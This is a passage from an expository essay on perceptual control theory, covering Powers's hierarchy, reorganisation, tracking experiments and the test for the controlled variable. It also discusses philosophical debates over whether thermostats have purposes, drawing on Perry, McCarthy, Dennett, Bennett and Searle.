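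The driver's lane loop acts through lower loops that control how the wheel feels in her hands. When the wind picks up, the lane loop changes the reference value for the position of her hands, and her arms move the wheel until it feels right. If a pothole jerks the wheel, her arms bring it back. A lower loop therefore controls the wheel's position as its own input, and the reference value for that input changes with every gust. In the same way, a higher loop that keeps her at a safe distance from lorries can change the lane loop's reference value from 0 to 20 cm.

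Two higher loops can also send different settings to the same lower loop. For example, one might keep the driver away from oncoming lorries by setting the lane loop to 20 cm to the right, while another keeps her away from parked cars by setting it to 20 cm to the left. If the settings average out, the lane loop works as it should and holds the car at 0, but the car is in neither of the positions that the higher loops set. Powers, Abbott and colleagues explain some inner conflicts this way, such as a person's attempt to be both firm and accommodating. An engineer who found the lane loop's reference value of 0 would not have found the goal of either higher loop, so a reference value identifies a purpose only at its own level.

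In the 1960 model, a higher loop sets a lower loop's reference value by selecting a record of an earlier perception from memory. The lower loop then acts until the present perception matches that record. A combination of records can also serve as a goal, so explorers who had seen cities and gold could search for a city of gold. If the selected record returns to the higher loop as though it were a new perception, the person imagines reaching the goal but does not move. Powers, Clark and McFarland explained dreams and mental planning this way, though they admitted that nobody understood how the brain makes such recordings.

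### The levels and the top

Powers, Abbott and colleagues list eleven levels of perception, which from lowest to highest are intensity, sensation, configuration, transition, event, relationship, category, sequence, program, principle and system concept. For the driver, the brightness of a headlamp might be an intensity, the car's place in its lane a relationship, the way to her office a program and considerate driving a principle. Many principles together form a system concept, such as physics, a religion or her idea of herself.

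The originators took seven years to notice and define the first five levels, and Powers and his later co-authors still call the list tentative. They seem to have found the levels largely by examining their own experience. The general idea that some loops set the goals of others has better support, for example from reflexes, than this particular order of eleven levels does.

In *Living Control Systems*, Powers used the highest level to explain why scientists were slow to accept his theory. He thought the theory conflicted with their concept of what an organism is, and that they could not change that concept without also changing the principles and methods below it. He may have been right, but the same explanation would also fit a theory that scientists rejected because it was wrong.

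No loop stands above the highest level, so that level's reference values must come from somewhere else. Powers, Clark and McFarland proposed that they come from random change. Nerve cells that do not yet belong to any loop form temporary connections, which send changing reference values to the highest existing loops. From outside, this looks like trial and error. The connections tend to last if the body does well while they are in place.

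### Reorganisation

Powers, Clark and McFarland judged the body's condition by its intrinsic variables, which are physiological states such as those behind hunger. Genes set the reference values for these variables, because this part of the system has to work before the animal has learned anything. When an intrinsic variable leaves its reference value, the nervous system starts to change its own connections at random, and the larger the error, the faster it changes them. The changes slow and stop when a new arrangement removes the error. Powers, Clark and McFarland called this process reorganisation.

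Suppose an animal starts to shiver when its core temperature drops. If cold air usually reaches its skin a few seconds earlier, random changes may eventually connect nerves in the skin to the input of the shivering loop. The animal then starts to shiver as soon as it feels the cold air. Its core temperature hardly drops any more, and the changes stop. Powers, Abbott and colleagues use this case to explain the learning that Pavlov studied. It could also explain the origin of the warning signals from the skin that Conant and Ashby admired in cows.

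In perceptual control theory, an animal learns a way of controlling something rather than a particular movement. A rat that has learned to press a lever with its left paw may next use its right paw, or back into the lever. A theory in which food strengthens the movement that preceded it has trouble explaining why the rat then makes a quite different one, but a loop that controls the food can use any of these movements.

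The theory has more trouble explaining people whose goals harm their bodies. A hunger striker's intrinsic errors grow for weeks, so reorganisation should speed up and soon disrupt the political goal that caused them. Some strikers give up, but others keep the same goal until they die. One could reply that the random changes happened not to alter that goal in time, or that people have intrinsic variables other than bodily needs. The first reply attributes the strikers' persistence to chance, and the second makes the theory hard to test until somebody specifies those variables.

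### Powers on Wiener and Ashby

Powers accepted Wiener's loop and its mathematics. He objected to a diagram in *Cybernetics* in which an arrow labelled "input" enters from the left and meets the feedback at a subtractor. Psychologists naturally took this input for a stimulus, but Powers pointed out that it is the reference value. Engineers draw it as coming from outside because people set the dials of machines, whereas in an organism it comes from inside. Powers wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose." The real sensory input is hidden at the point where the feedback path leaves the output, and the diagram shows no disturbances. Powers wanted to relabel the "output" arrow, which leaves on the right, as irrelevant side effects.

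Powers took the idea behind reorganisation from Ashby. His intrinsic variables are Ashby's essential variables under another name, and both men relied on random changes that stop once these variables return to acceptable values. But the homeostat's uniselectors did nothing until a magnet had passed its limit, whereas reorganisation speeds up gradually as the error grows. Powers also used random change only for learning. Once an animal has learned to control something, it copes with new disturbances through its existing loops.

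Ashby's and Powers's accounts differ most over everyday control. Ashby and Conant preferred a regulator that responds to the cause of a disturbance and thought control by error was primitive. For Powers, control by error was the normal case. Joslyn sides mainly with Powers in *Semantic Control Systems* (1995). He argues that perfect control by cause is possible in principle but requires an exact, well-timed response to every disturbance, and a complicated environment produces far too many of them. A loop that measures the result can correct whatever its last response missed.

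### Input, output and the choice of description

Many control engineers and cyberneticians would see little difference between controlling input and controlling output. A correspondent in *Closed Loop* told Powers that he could not see the conflict between engineering diagrams and living control systems. When someone drives a car, he wrote, the input is the path to follow and the output is the car's position. In his terms the driver controls the output, because the car's position is what stays steady. He and Powers agree about the driver but use "output" differently. Powers means the steering, *o*, while the correspondent means the car's resulting position, *o* + *d*.

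Joslyn makes the more general point that we can group a control system's disturbances, actions and controlled variable in more than one way. If we treat the controlled variable as a fixed background, we are left with a regular relation between disturbances and actions, or stimulus and response. It is natural to see the driver this way, since a passenger can observe the wind and the steering but not the driver's perceptions. The equation *o* ≈ *r* − *d* supports Joslyn's point, because for a fixed *r* it predicts the steering from the wind almost perfectly.

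Joslyn nevertheless thinks the stimulus-response description is incomplete, because the relation holds only as long as the loop maintains it. When someone turns a thermostat's dial, the heater responds differently to the same weather. When the driver moves over for the lorries, her response to the same wind changes from −98 to −78.4. Someone who had recorded only winds and responses would need a new rule each time and couldn't explain why it had changed.

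Marken finds the same problem in manual control theory, which engineers have used since the Second World War to study how people fly aircraft and do similar tasks. Its mathematics is the same as Powers's, but it places the reference value on the display, outside the person. Powers had imagined a pilot who deliberately keeps the artificial horizon above its mark to lose height. An experimenter would record a constant error, but the pilot would see none. The experimenter can only stop and persuade the pilot to aim for the mark, and the data then no longer show that the pilot could have chosen anything else.

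An engineer can avoid these mistakes by drawing the sensor separately and putting the reference value inside the person, and then the disagreement is only about terminology. Powers said that control engineers knew the behavioural illusion well, and that their labels did no practical harm if the aim was to stop pilots from flying into the ground. The labels do harm when a psychologist wants to know what the pilot is trying to do, because using them means assuming the answer.

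## Experiments on controlled perceptions

A psychologist learns little about a pilot's goal by watching his hands, because they move mainly to counteract the wind. Powers suggested disturbing a variable that the person might be controlling. If the person is controlling it, the disturbance should have much less effect than it otherwise would. Perceptual control theorists call this method the test for the controlled variable. The example of the cat at the mousehole calls for the same kind of test, since it can rule out some of the goals that would fit the cat's behaviour.

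### The test for the controlled variable

Marken (2001), in *More Mind Readings*, and Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, describe the test, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the person is controlling.
2. Disturb it, and work out how much it would change if nothing opposed the disturbance.
3. Measure how much it does change. If it changes about as much as expected, drop the guess and try another.
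4. If it changes much less, check that the person's own actions cancel the disturbance and that the person can sense the variable.
5. Keep trying other disturbances, especially ones that would separate the guess from its rivals.

Powers's demonstration uses two rubber bands knotted together. The experimenter and the subject each put a finger in one loop, and the subject tries to keep the knot over a mark on the table. If the bands are equally stretchy and both are taut, the knot lies halfway between the two fingers. Suppose the experimenter pulls back 10 cm. The knot would move 5 cm if the subject did nothing, but he pulls back 9.6 cm and it moves only 0.2 cm, so the knot's distance from the mark is probably a controlled variable.

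The fourth step is necessary because a drawing pin through the knot would also have kept it still, even if the subject took his finger away. The comparison with the expected change matters too. The knot would stay halfway between the fingers whatever the subject did, so the expected change in its position relative to them is zero, and we can't infer anything about his purpose from its steadiness.

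Powers also invented a game with four coins. The subject arranges them to satisfy a condition she keeps secret. The experimenter changes the arrangement, and the subject either corrects it or says "no error". Suppose she lays out a square in which the penny and the nickel show heads and the dime and the quarter show tails. The table lists three guesses about her condition and three changes to the arrangement.

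| Experimenter's change | The coins form a square | The penny and nickel show heads | Two coins show heads and two show tails | Subject's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides the dime away | No longer true | Still true | Still true | "No error" |
| Turns over the penny and the dime | Still true | No longer true | Still true | "No error" |
| Turns over the penny | Still true | No longer true | No longer true | Corrects it |

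Only the third guess fits all three replies. The experimenter may stop once he can make three changes that the subject will correct and three that she won't. But "an even number of heads" also fits the replies in the table. To exclude it, he could turn over both coins that show heads, which leaves no heads. Zero is an even number, so the subject would correct this change only if she wanted two of each. The test can eliminate guesses, but it can't rule out that someone will think of a better one.

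### Tracking a hidden disturbance

Powers put the test on a computer in 1978. A practised subject held a handle and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, on a screen. The computer set the cursor's position by adding a slowly varying random disturbance to the handle's position. The subject could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Powers described six experiments, and a typical run lasted a minute. He did not report how many people took part, but said that any practised subject would produce the same basic pattern.

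In the first experiment, the subject held the cursor at the centre of the screen. The cursor strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second, the subject chose another position and held the cursor there just as well, so the apparatus had not set the reference value. In the third, the subject moved the cursor in a slow rhythm. When the disturbance began, the handle's movements became irregular but the cursor kept its rhythm, although Powers judged this only by eye. The fourth experiment demonstrated the behavioural illusion by changing how the handle affected the cursor.

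In these experiments, the handle's correlation with the disturbance, which the subject could not see, was usually stronger than 0.99, while its correlation with the visible cursor the subject was controlling was usually below 0.1. A stimulus-response psychologist looking for the stimulus that explained the subject's movements would therefore have rejected the cursor, even though it was the subject's only source of information about the disturbance.

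For the fifth experiment, Powers showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The handle moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others, and the subject picked one to hold still. To identify it, Powers calculated a stability factor:

*S* = 1 − √(*V*exp/*V*obs)

*V*obs is the observed variance of a cursor's position. *V*exp is the variance we would expect if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated and their variances therefore added up. Suppose each has a variance of 100, so the expected variance is 200. If their correlation is −0.99, the observed variance is 100 + 100 − 2 × 0.99 × 100 = 2, and *S* is 1 − √(200/2) = −9. If the handle and the disturbance are unrelated, *S* is 0.

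Powers typically found values of *S* between −4 and −9 for a controlled cursor. For the other cursors, *S* was between −1 and 1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. When he covered the controlled cursor with cardboard, the subject lost control of it, but covering the others had no effect. This is good evidence that the feedback loop included the subject's view of the cursor.

In the last experiment, Powers asked people to hold some other aspect of the display constant. Many were baffled at first. Some then kept two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down, and others kept three cursors in a straight line. Powers counted 16 things that a person could control with the one handle, though only one at a time, and neither the display nor the handle determined which one.

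### Finding the object that someone moves on purpose

Marken used a similar task in 1983 for what he called mind reading. A joystick moved a square and a diamond on a screen in the same direction, and each had its own hidden disturbance. The subject moved one object as she liked and switched to the other whenever she heard a tone. An observer could not tell from the movements which object she was moving on purpose.

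Marken's program continuously calculated a stability factor for the square. He defined it as the expected variance divided by the observed variance (*V*exp/*V*obs), so control makes it greater than 1. Two people took part, one of whom had Marken's initials. In a comparison run, someone moved the joystick without looking at the screen. The table gives the factor at the end of each period between tones.

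| Object the subject was supposed to move | IW | RM | Control run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.43 | 1.86 | 0.94 |
| Diamond | 0.96 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Square | 1.20 | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| Diamond | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Square | 1.33 | 1.96 | 0.93 |
| Diamond | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Square | 1.23 | 1.62 | 1.26 |

The factor rises and falls with every switch, as Marken predicted, and this alternation is more convincing than any single value. His threshold for control was 1.2, and IW's second period with the square only just reached it. The last value in the control run is above the threshold, although nobody was controlling anything on the screen. Marken put the probability of such a false alarm at 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one false alarm in seven independent periods is about 30 per cent.

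These numbers are less impressive than Powers's partly because the subjects were moving the square deliberately. Suppose the disturbance has a variance of 1 and a subject controls the square perfectly while moving it with a variance of 4. The joystick must both produce those movements and cancel the disturbance, so its variance is 5. The expected variance is then 5 + 1 = 6 and the observed variance is 4, which gives a factor of only 1.5 despite perfect control.

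A later version had five objects, and the subject moved one of them in a pattern. Marken's program calculated the correlation between each object's position and its own disturbance. With the same variances as above, the correlation is 0 for the controlled object and about 0.41 for each of the others. Marken reported that the program reliably identified the right object as the one with the correlation closest to 0. It did not need information about where the subject wanted the object to be at any moment, but it could test only the possibilities that he had given it. If someone had been controlling the point midway between two objects, the program could have identified that point only if midpoints were among those possibilities.

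### Three models of one person

Predicting movements before they happen is a more demanding test of a theory. *Models and their worlds* (Bourbon and Powers, 1993) compared three models with one person's performance. The person used a handle to keep a cursor level with a moving target for a minute. In the first phase, the target moved up and down at a constant speed. In the second, its speed changed unpredictably. In the third, a hidden disturbance also moved the cursor. Bourbon and Powers fitted the models to the first phase and left them unchanged afterwards. They ran the models a few minutes before the person did the task, and the person had no practice in the two new conditions.

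The stimulus-response model made the handle's position a linear function of the target's position. The "cognitive" model learned the target's average movement in the first phase and then repeated it. The control model compared the gap between cursor and target with a reference value and moved the handle at a speed proportional to the difference. Only its reference value and the strength of its response came from the person's data. The table gives the published correlations between the predicted and actual handle positions.

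| Phase | Stimulus-response model | "Cognitive" model | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Regular target | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.989 |
| 2: Irregular target | 0.989 | 0.230 | 0.981 |
| 3: Irregular target and hidden disturbance | 0.296 | 0.119 | 0.996 |

The 0.989 for the stimulus-response model must be a mistake. A rising straight-line function of the target has the same correlation with the handle as the target itself, and Bourbon and Powers reported that correlation as 0.966. The control model therefore did best in all three phases. The difference matters in the third phase, because the other two models could not respond to a disturbance of the cursor.

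The control model's correlation of 0.996 is limited evidence that it works as the person does, because anyone who keeps the cursor on the target has to move the handle by roughly the target's movement minus the disturbance. Any two successful trackers will therefore move their handles in nearly the same way, even if they work quite differently inside. The person's small mistakes are a better test of the model. In the third phase, the cursor's position had a correlation of 0.940 with the target and 0.969 with the control model's prediction. The model thus left about 6 per cent of the variance in the cursor's position unexplained, compared with about 12 per cent when assuming that the cursor would be on the target, so it had captured something about how this person lagged and overshot.

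Bourbon and Powers built the two losing models themselves. They argued that these models could succeed only by comparing the cursor with the target and acting on the difference, which would make them control models. That argument is fair, but many current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, and the experiment does not test the control model against any of them. Cao and colleagues, who had no stake in Powers's theory, found that healthy people respond sooner to errors than to the target's own movement. Bourbon and Powers's model can't represent this difference because it has no delay and uses only the gap between the cursor and the target.

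Marken obtained a similar result in a task that looks more like stimulus and response. The subject moved a cursor one way or the other according to its colour. When Marken added a hidden disturbance, a control model explained 87 per cent of the variance in the mouse's movements, compared with 47 per cent for a causal model, which again could not correct for the disturbance. Marken contrasts such fits with those in published psychology experiments, which he and a colleague estimated explained 34 per cent of the variance on average. He suspects that much of the rest comes from people having different purposes. This may be right, but most experiments don't give people a task in which success largely determines how the hand must move.

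### How much of the hierarchy has support?

Tracking experiments provide strong evidence that people can control what they see and choose its reference value, but much less evidence for Powers's eleven levels. In 1978 he found a three-level model almost indistinguishable from a real subject, and the one-level model that he and Bourbon used in 1993 also fitted well. The number of levels evidently makes little difference to the fit when the task is this simple.

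One experiment by Marken and Powers did require a model with a second level. Powers described it in a note to a later reprint of Bourbon and Powers's article. Without warning, the computer reversed the effect of the handle on the cursor, much as Ashby had reversed connections in the homeostat. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and the one-level model both drove the cursor further from the target. The person then recovered, but the model did not. Marken and Powers added a second level that detected the runaway and reversed the first level's response, and the new model behaved like the person. This is good evidence for one process supervising another. But the added level worked by reversing the response of the level below, whereas the levels in Powers's hierarchy mostly set reference values for the levels below them.

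Marken found some support for Powers's ordering of the levels in the speed at which people can play trills, speak and type. He argued that people can produce these sequences only as fast as they can perceive them, and that higher-level perceptions take longer. However, almost any theory would predict that complex patterns take longer to perceive than simple ones.

Some neural evidence comes from *Basal ganglia outputs map instantaneous position coordinates during behavior* (2015), in which Joseph Barter, Henry Yin and colleagues recorded from cells in the substantia nigra, one of the brain's main output stations for movement, while mice moved freely. The cells' firing rates closely followed the position of the animal's head. Barter and colleagues suggested that these signals set reference values for lower-level loops that control posture. That would fit Powers's hierarchy well, but the firing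 rates would also follow position if the cells simply signalled the head's actual position. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to push the head aside and see whether the signal changed with it or stayed at the value for the intended position.

Yin also wrote the foreword to Marken's 2014 book, and Bourbon, Powers and Marken all promoted the theory. Most of the direct evidence for it therefore comes from a small group of advocates. Anyone with a computer can check the tracking results, so this is no reason to doubt them. It matters more for the choice of tasks and rival models, because a sceptic might have chosen harder ones. Marken noted that psychologists still rarely used the test.

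### Catching a ball

Research on how baseball players catch fly balls shows how the test works outside a tracking task. One hypothesis was that fielders run so that the ball's image rises at a constant speed. According to Marken, Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser tested this in 1995 with a video camera on the fielder's shoulder. The image's acceleration varied considerably with the ball's path, so they rejected the hypothesis. The image did keep moving in a straight line, and Marken accepted this straight path as the controlled variable.

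In 2004 Shaffer and colleagues tested the same idea on dogs chasing a Frisbee, which flies much less regularly than a ball. The dogs caught it, but its image no longer followed a single straight line. If people and dogs chase things in the same way, the straight path was probably a side effect of controlling something else. Similarly, a driver who stays in the middle of her lane also keeps a constant distance from the kerb, but only until the lane widens. Marken's model of a fielder fitted best when it controlled the speed of the image, and in 2014 he still described the question as disputed.

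When two variables rise and fall together, an experimenter can build a separate model to control each one and compare how well the models fit the behaviour. Powers did this in 1971 with rats that pressed a lever to avoid electric shocks. One model controlled the rate of shocks and the other controlled the probability of a shock. Both came within one press a minute of the rats' behaviour. The probability model fitted significantly better, though a model that controlled some other variable might have fitted better still.

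### Speed and curvature

People slow down when they draw a tight bend. In many drawing movements, speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of curvature, which is the radius of the circle that best matches the curve at that point:

*V* = *kR*^(1/3)

Many researchers take this power law as a clue to how the nervous system produces movement. Marken and Shaffer disagreed in *The power law of movement* (2017), where they argued that it is a statistical artefact and an example of the behavioural illusion. Their argument starts from the way researchers calculate *V* and *R*. Both come from the same record of the hand's position, and by definition

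*V* = *D*^(1/3)*R*^(1/3)

where *D* depends on the hand's velocity and acceleration. A researcher who leaves *D* out of the analysis will find an exponent near 1/3 whenever *D* has little correlation with *R*. Marken and Shaffer concluded that the law reveals nothing about how curvature affects speed.

The equation is correct, but a movement can satisfy it without following the law. For example, a hand can trace an ellipse 4 cm long and 2 cm wide by swinging smoothly back and forth along its length and width at once, like two pendulums at right angles, or it can trace the same ellipse at a constant speed.

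| Place on the ellipse | *R* (cm) | Smooth swing: *V* (cm/s) | Smooth swing: *D* | Constant speed: *V* (cm/s) | Constant speed: *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp end | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat side | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The equation holds for both movements, but the power law holds only for the first, where *R* is eight times larger on the flat side and the speed is twice as high. In the second, speed does not depend on curvature.

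Myrka Zago and colleagues made this kind of reply in *The speed-curvature power law of movements: a reappraisal* (2018). They gave mathematical and physical examples that violate the law. They also noted that the exponent in human drawing changes with the shape and surroundings, and used data from crawling fruit fly larvae to show that the law did not depend on how they calculated curvature. Their case seems stronger on the main point, since a definition that permits any exponent cannot explain why people so often produce one near 1/3. Marken and Shaffer are still right that the law does not show that curvature slows the hand. It also doesn't show what the person is trying to do, which we would have to find out by disturbing the movement.

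### Raising one's own goals

The psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, who studied how goals affect motivation, objected in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003) that a control loop only reduces errors, whereas people also create them by setting themselves harder goals. Suppose a runner wants to finish 10 km in 50 minutes and does so. Her error is now zero, so a single loop would make no further change, but she decides to aim for 48 minutes.

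This objection applies to a theory with a single fixed goal, but not to Powers's hierarchy, in which a higher loop can change the reference value of a lower one. Perhaps the runner is only fifteenth in her club and also wants to be among the ten fastest members. Aiming for 48 minutes creates a two-minute error in the lower loop in order to reduce the error in the higher one.

Locke and Bandura could reply that this only moves the question up a level, since the runner must also have decided to aim for the top ten. For Powers, the highest goals come from reorganisation, which speeds up when an intrinsic variable such as hunger is in error. But a healthy, well-fed runner has no obvious bodily error that would make her want to run faster. Locke and Bandura find it more natural to say that people set themselves challenges because they look ahead and value achievement, though this doesn't explain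 how the runner arrives at a goal of 48 minutes rather than 45.

The test could help show what the woman controls. If she controls her rank, she should stop raising her goal if several faster runners leave the club and she moves into the top ten without improving. If she still went on to aim for 46 minutes, a defender of the theory could suggest that she controls her rate of improvement instead. An injury that slowed her progress would then be a disturbance, and she should train harder or differently to make up for it. Nobody could refute a theorist who was free to invent a new variable after every failure, but each guess can fail, as the straight path did with the Frisbee.

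## The thermostat objection and the replies to it

A household thermostat easily passes the test for the controlled variable. Opening a window in January should cool the room by several degrees, but the heating comes on and the temperature hardly changes. Cutting the wire from the sensor then ends the control. Powers would conclude that the thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor. Most people would accept this but would not say that the thermostat has a purpose of its own.

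Critics have turned this reluctance into an argument against mechanical definitions of purpose. Three statements cannot all be true:

1. Anything that meets the criterion has a purpose of its own.
2. A thermostat meets the criterion.
3. A thermostat has no purpose of its own.

The critics accept the second and third statements and reject the first, so they conclude that the criterion is not sufficient for purpose. It could still be necessary, because purposeful behaviour might require feedback together with something else. The words "of its own" are needed because a thermostat does serve a purpose, as a hammer does.

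### Perry's version of 1917

In his rejoinder of 1950, Taylor pointed out that Perry had reviewed a nearly identical thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam governor among his examples. Perry was looking for whatever separates living things from falling stones and cooling water, which also tend towards some end state. He proposed "complementary adjustment", in which the environment's effect *E* and the system's response *R* add up to a constant result:

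*E* + *R* = *C*

If a draught takes 3 degrees from a room and the furnace adds 3, the sum is 0 and the temperature stays the same. Perry required the disturbance to vary independently of the system, and the system to respond with energy from its own reserve. A candle flame returns to its old shape after a gust of wind only because the gust has stopped. The flame does nothing to oppose the gust, so Perry excluded it, and he excluded the whirlpool for the same reason. The governor and the thermostat met his conditions. He thought it accidental that people had designed them, since such mechanisms might equally have arisen in nature.

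Perry thought it would not be nonsense to call the set temperature good for the heating plant and an open window bad for it, but he did not conclude that a thermostat has a purpose. He preferred to reserve words such as "good" and "bad" for behaviour that an animal can modify. A thermostat responds to the temperature by a fixed rule, and although the result is constant, the response does not occur because of it. Perry thus raised the objection and answered it by adding a condition, 26 years before Rosenblueth and colleagues published. He also treated the matter partly as a choice of words, and wrote that the important thing was "to distinguish principles, and not to label them".

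### Five systems and seven criteria

The table applies the cybernetic criteria to five systems. It uses Nagel's independence condition as stated, despite the doubts about which variables the condition covers.

| Criterion | Ball in a bowl | Household thermostat | Homing torpedo | Homeostat | Hungry fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback, as defined in 1943 | No: gravity supplies the energy | Yes: the temperature error switches the heating | Yes: the difference in loudness turns the rudder | Yes, once stable: a displaced magnet drives currents that return it | Yes: it corrects its path by scent and sight |
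| Sommerhoff's directive correlation | No: the ball's position fixes the force, so they cannot be mismatched | Yes, within a tolerance: colder weather brings more heating | Yes: the ship's movements change the torpedo's course to match | Yes: reversing one connection leads to a matching change in another | Yes: the prey's movements change the fox's path to match |
| Plasticity and persistence | Yes: it reaches the bottom from any side and after a push | Yes: it restores the temperature after a cold night or an open window | Yes: it reaches the ship from many directions and after a distraction | Yes: its magnets return from either side | Yes: it finds food by many routes and gets round obstacles |
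| Nagel's independence condition | No: only one force is possible at each position | Yes: the heating could be on or off at any temperature | Yes: the rudder could take any angle at any loudness | Yes: the switches could take any position, wherever the magnets are | Yes: it could move in any direction, wherever the food is |
| Ashby's adaptation | No: it has no essential variables | No: the temperature matters to the owner's survival | No: success destroys it | In name only: crossing its limits does it no harm | Yes: food keeps its blood glucose within limits |
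| Ashby's ultrastability | No: nothing reshapes the bowl | No: its wiring is fixed | No: its wiring is fixed | Yes: it rewires itself until it is stable | Only if it learns by random trial and error |
| Powers's control of perception | No: it senses nothing | Yes: it holds the sensor's reading near the dial setting | Yes: it keeps the loudness equal on both sides | Yes, loosely: it holds its magnets near the centre | Yes: it varies its movements to bring the scent closer |

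The thermostat and the torpedo get the same verdict in every row, so anyone who thinks only the torpedo has a purpose must be relying on something outside these criteria. The torpedo chases something, which may be enough to make it look alive. Okasha cites studies suggesting that people are biased from a young age towards seeing purpose where there is none. If so, our judgement that the torpedo has a purpose is less trustworthy than our judgement that the thermostat has none.

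Only Ashby's two criteria exclude the thermostat. His account of adaptation also excludes the torpedo, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had chosen as a model of purpose. The homeostat does meet the criterion of ultrastability, but Bigelow compared it to a ball bearing falling out of a box. A critic who thinks no more highly of the homeostat than of a thermostat could repeat the objection with the homeostat as the example.

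### Accepting that thermostats have goals

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs and goals. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person.

McCarthy considered a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather, whether the heating is on, or its own beliefs. He added that we need not suppose it understands the concept of "too cold", because the phrase belongs to our language.

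The philosopher John Searle ridiculed the idea. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's thermostat had, to which McCarthy replied with the three beliefs. Searle called this his favourite exaggerated claim for the computer, though he admired McCarthy's courage.

McCarthy was more careful than the story suggests. He wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, and he preferred to ascribe only as many beliefs as were needed to explain what a machine does, which means ascribing none to a stone that never changes. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats.

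A ball in a bowl is a harder case, because someone could say it believes it is off-centre and wants to be in the middle. One reason to reject this description is that the belief could never be false, since the ball's actual position determines what it does. A thermostat can be wrong, because a lamp beside it makes it respond as if the whole room were warm. McCarthy allowed for such errors by suggesting a slightly richer ascription, in which the thermostat has one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be.

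Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat hardly meets McCarthy's own test for legitimacy, that the ascription express the same information about a machine as about a person. If a man believes that his room is too cold, we expect him to shut the window, put on a jumper or complain when someone asks how he is. If we say the same of a thermostat, we expect only that it will signal the furnace. McCarthy could answer that the man's other beliefs and abilities account for the difference, and that the thermostat shares only this one belief. That is reasonable, but it reduces the shared belief to a switch position that depends on the temperature and controls the heating.

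### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) reached a similar conclusion from the way people predict behaviour. He distinguishes three strategies. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an alarm clock will do from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the clock will ring at the time set on the dial, as its makers intended, but has to return to physics if the clock is filled with liquid helium. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

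Dennett claims that anything whose behaviour this last strategy predicts reliably and voluminously is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". His examples range from people and chess computers to clams, which he says keep their shells closed until they are convinced the danger has passed. A more modest example is the thermostat, which he says turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough.

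The strategy also works to some extent for lightning. An electrician helped Dennett to protect a water pump by telling him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths. Lightning has no sensor and no reference value, so a criterion based only on successful prediction could admit even more than the cybernetic ones. Dennett's condition that behavior be "voluminously" predictable helps to exclude lightning, because the strategy yields only a few useful predictions about it. But the same is true of a thermostat, and he doesn't say how many predictions are enough.

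Bennett proposed a stricter rule, which he called the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical or mechanical explanation covers just those cases. We can explain them together by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food, which adds information that the mechanical explanations lack.

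A household thermostat seems to fail Bennett's condition, because a single mechanism explains every time the heating comes on. The torpedo seems to fail as well, whereas a fox that digs, stalks and raids dustbins passes. But the condition may also exclude simple organisms. If one chemical pathway explained everything a bacterium did to reach food, Bennett would have no reason to attribute a goal to it, even if it survived by finding food.

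McCarthy answered the thermostat objection by considering all thermostats together. One may use a strip of metal that bends and another an electronic sensor, but "too cold", "too hot" and "OK" describe the states of both. He therefore thought that the ascribed beliefs vary less from one thermostat to another than the mechanisms do. This variety is among the designs of many machines, rather than among the actions of one animal, as Bennett asks. It makes "too cold" a useful general description, just as "slow" is for both spring-wound and electronic clocks, but it doesn't make any particular thermostat more like a fox.

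### Searle's borrowed purposes

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) explains why such descriptions come naturally. People say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle takes these remarks as metaphors. We speak of our tools as if they had purposes because they are extensions of our own. On this view, the thermostat's purpose comes from the people who make and use it, whereas a person's purposes are intrinsic.

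Searle's main argument is about understanding. He imagines himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols so well that his answers look like those of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, so he concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Supporters of artificial intelligence replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands. Searle answered with a version of the thermostat objection that concerns understanding instead of purpose. He argued that if the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, all sorts of systems with no mental life would count as having one.

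Searle's argument does not settle whether a thermostat has a goal. A bacterium may swim towards food without understanding anything, and the cyberneticians wanted a definition that covered such cases. Searle's remark about metaphor explains why people would talk about a thermostat's goals even if it had none, but they might talk the same way if it had one.

The idea that a machine borrows its purpose from people excludes the thermostat, the torpedo and the homeostat, but not the fox. It also explains why a thermostat's purpose can change while the device stays the same. A family that normally uses it for comfort may set it to 5 °C before a holiday to stop the pipes from freezing. But it is less clear that having a designer prevents something from having purposes of its own. Farmers breed sheepdogs to herd sheep, and engineers could alter a bacterium so that it swam towards a pollutant. The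 dog surely still has aims of its own when it chases a ball, and the bacterium would steer as other bacteria do. So something other than having a designer must explain why the thermostat's purpose is only borrowed.

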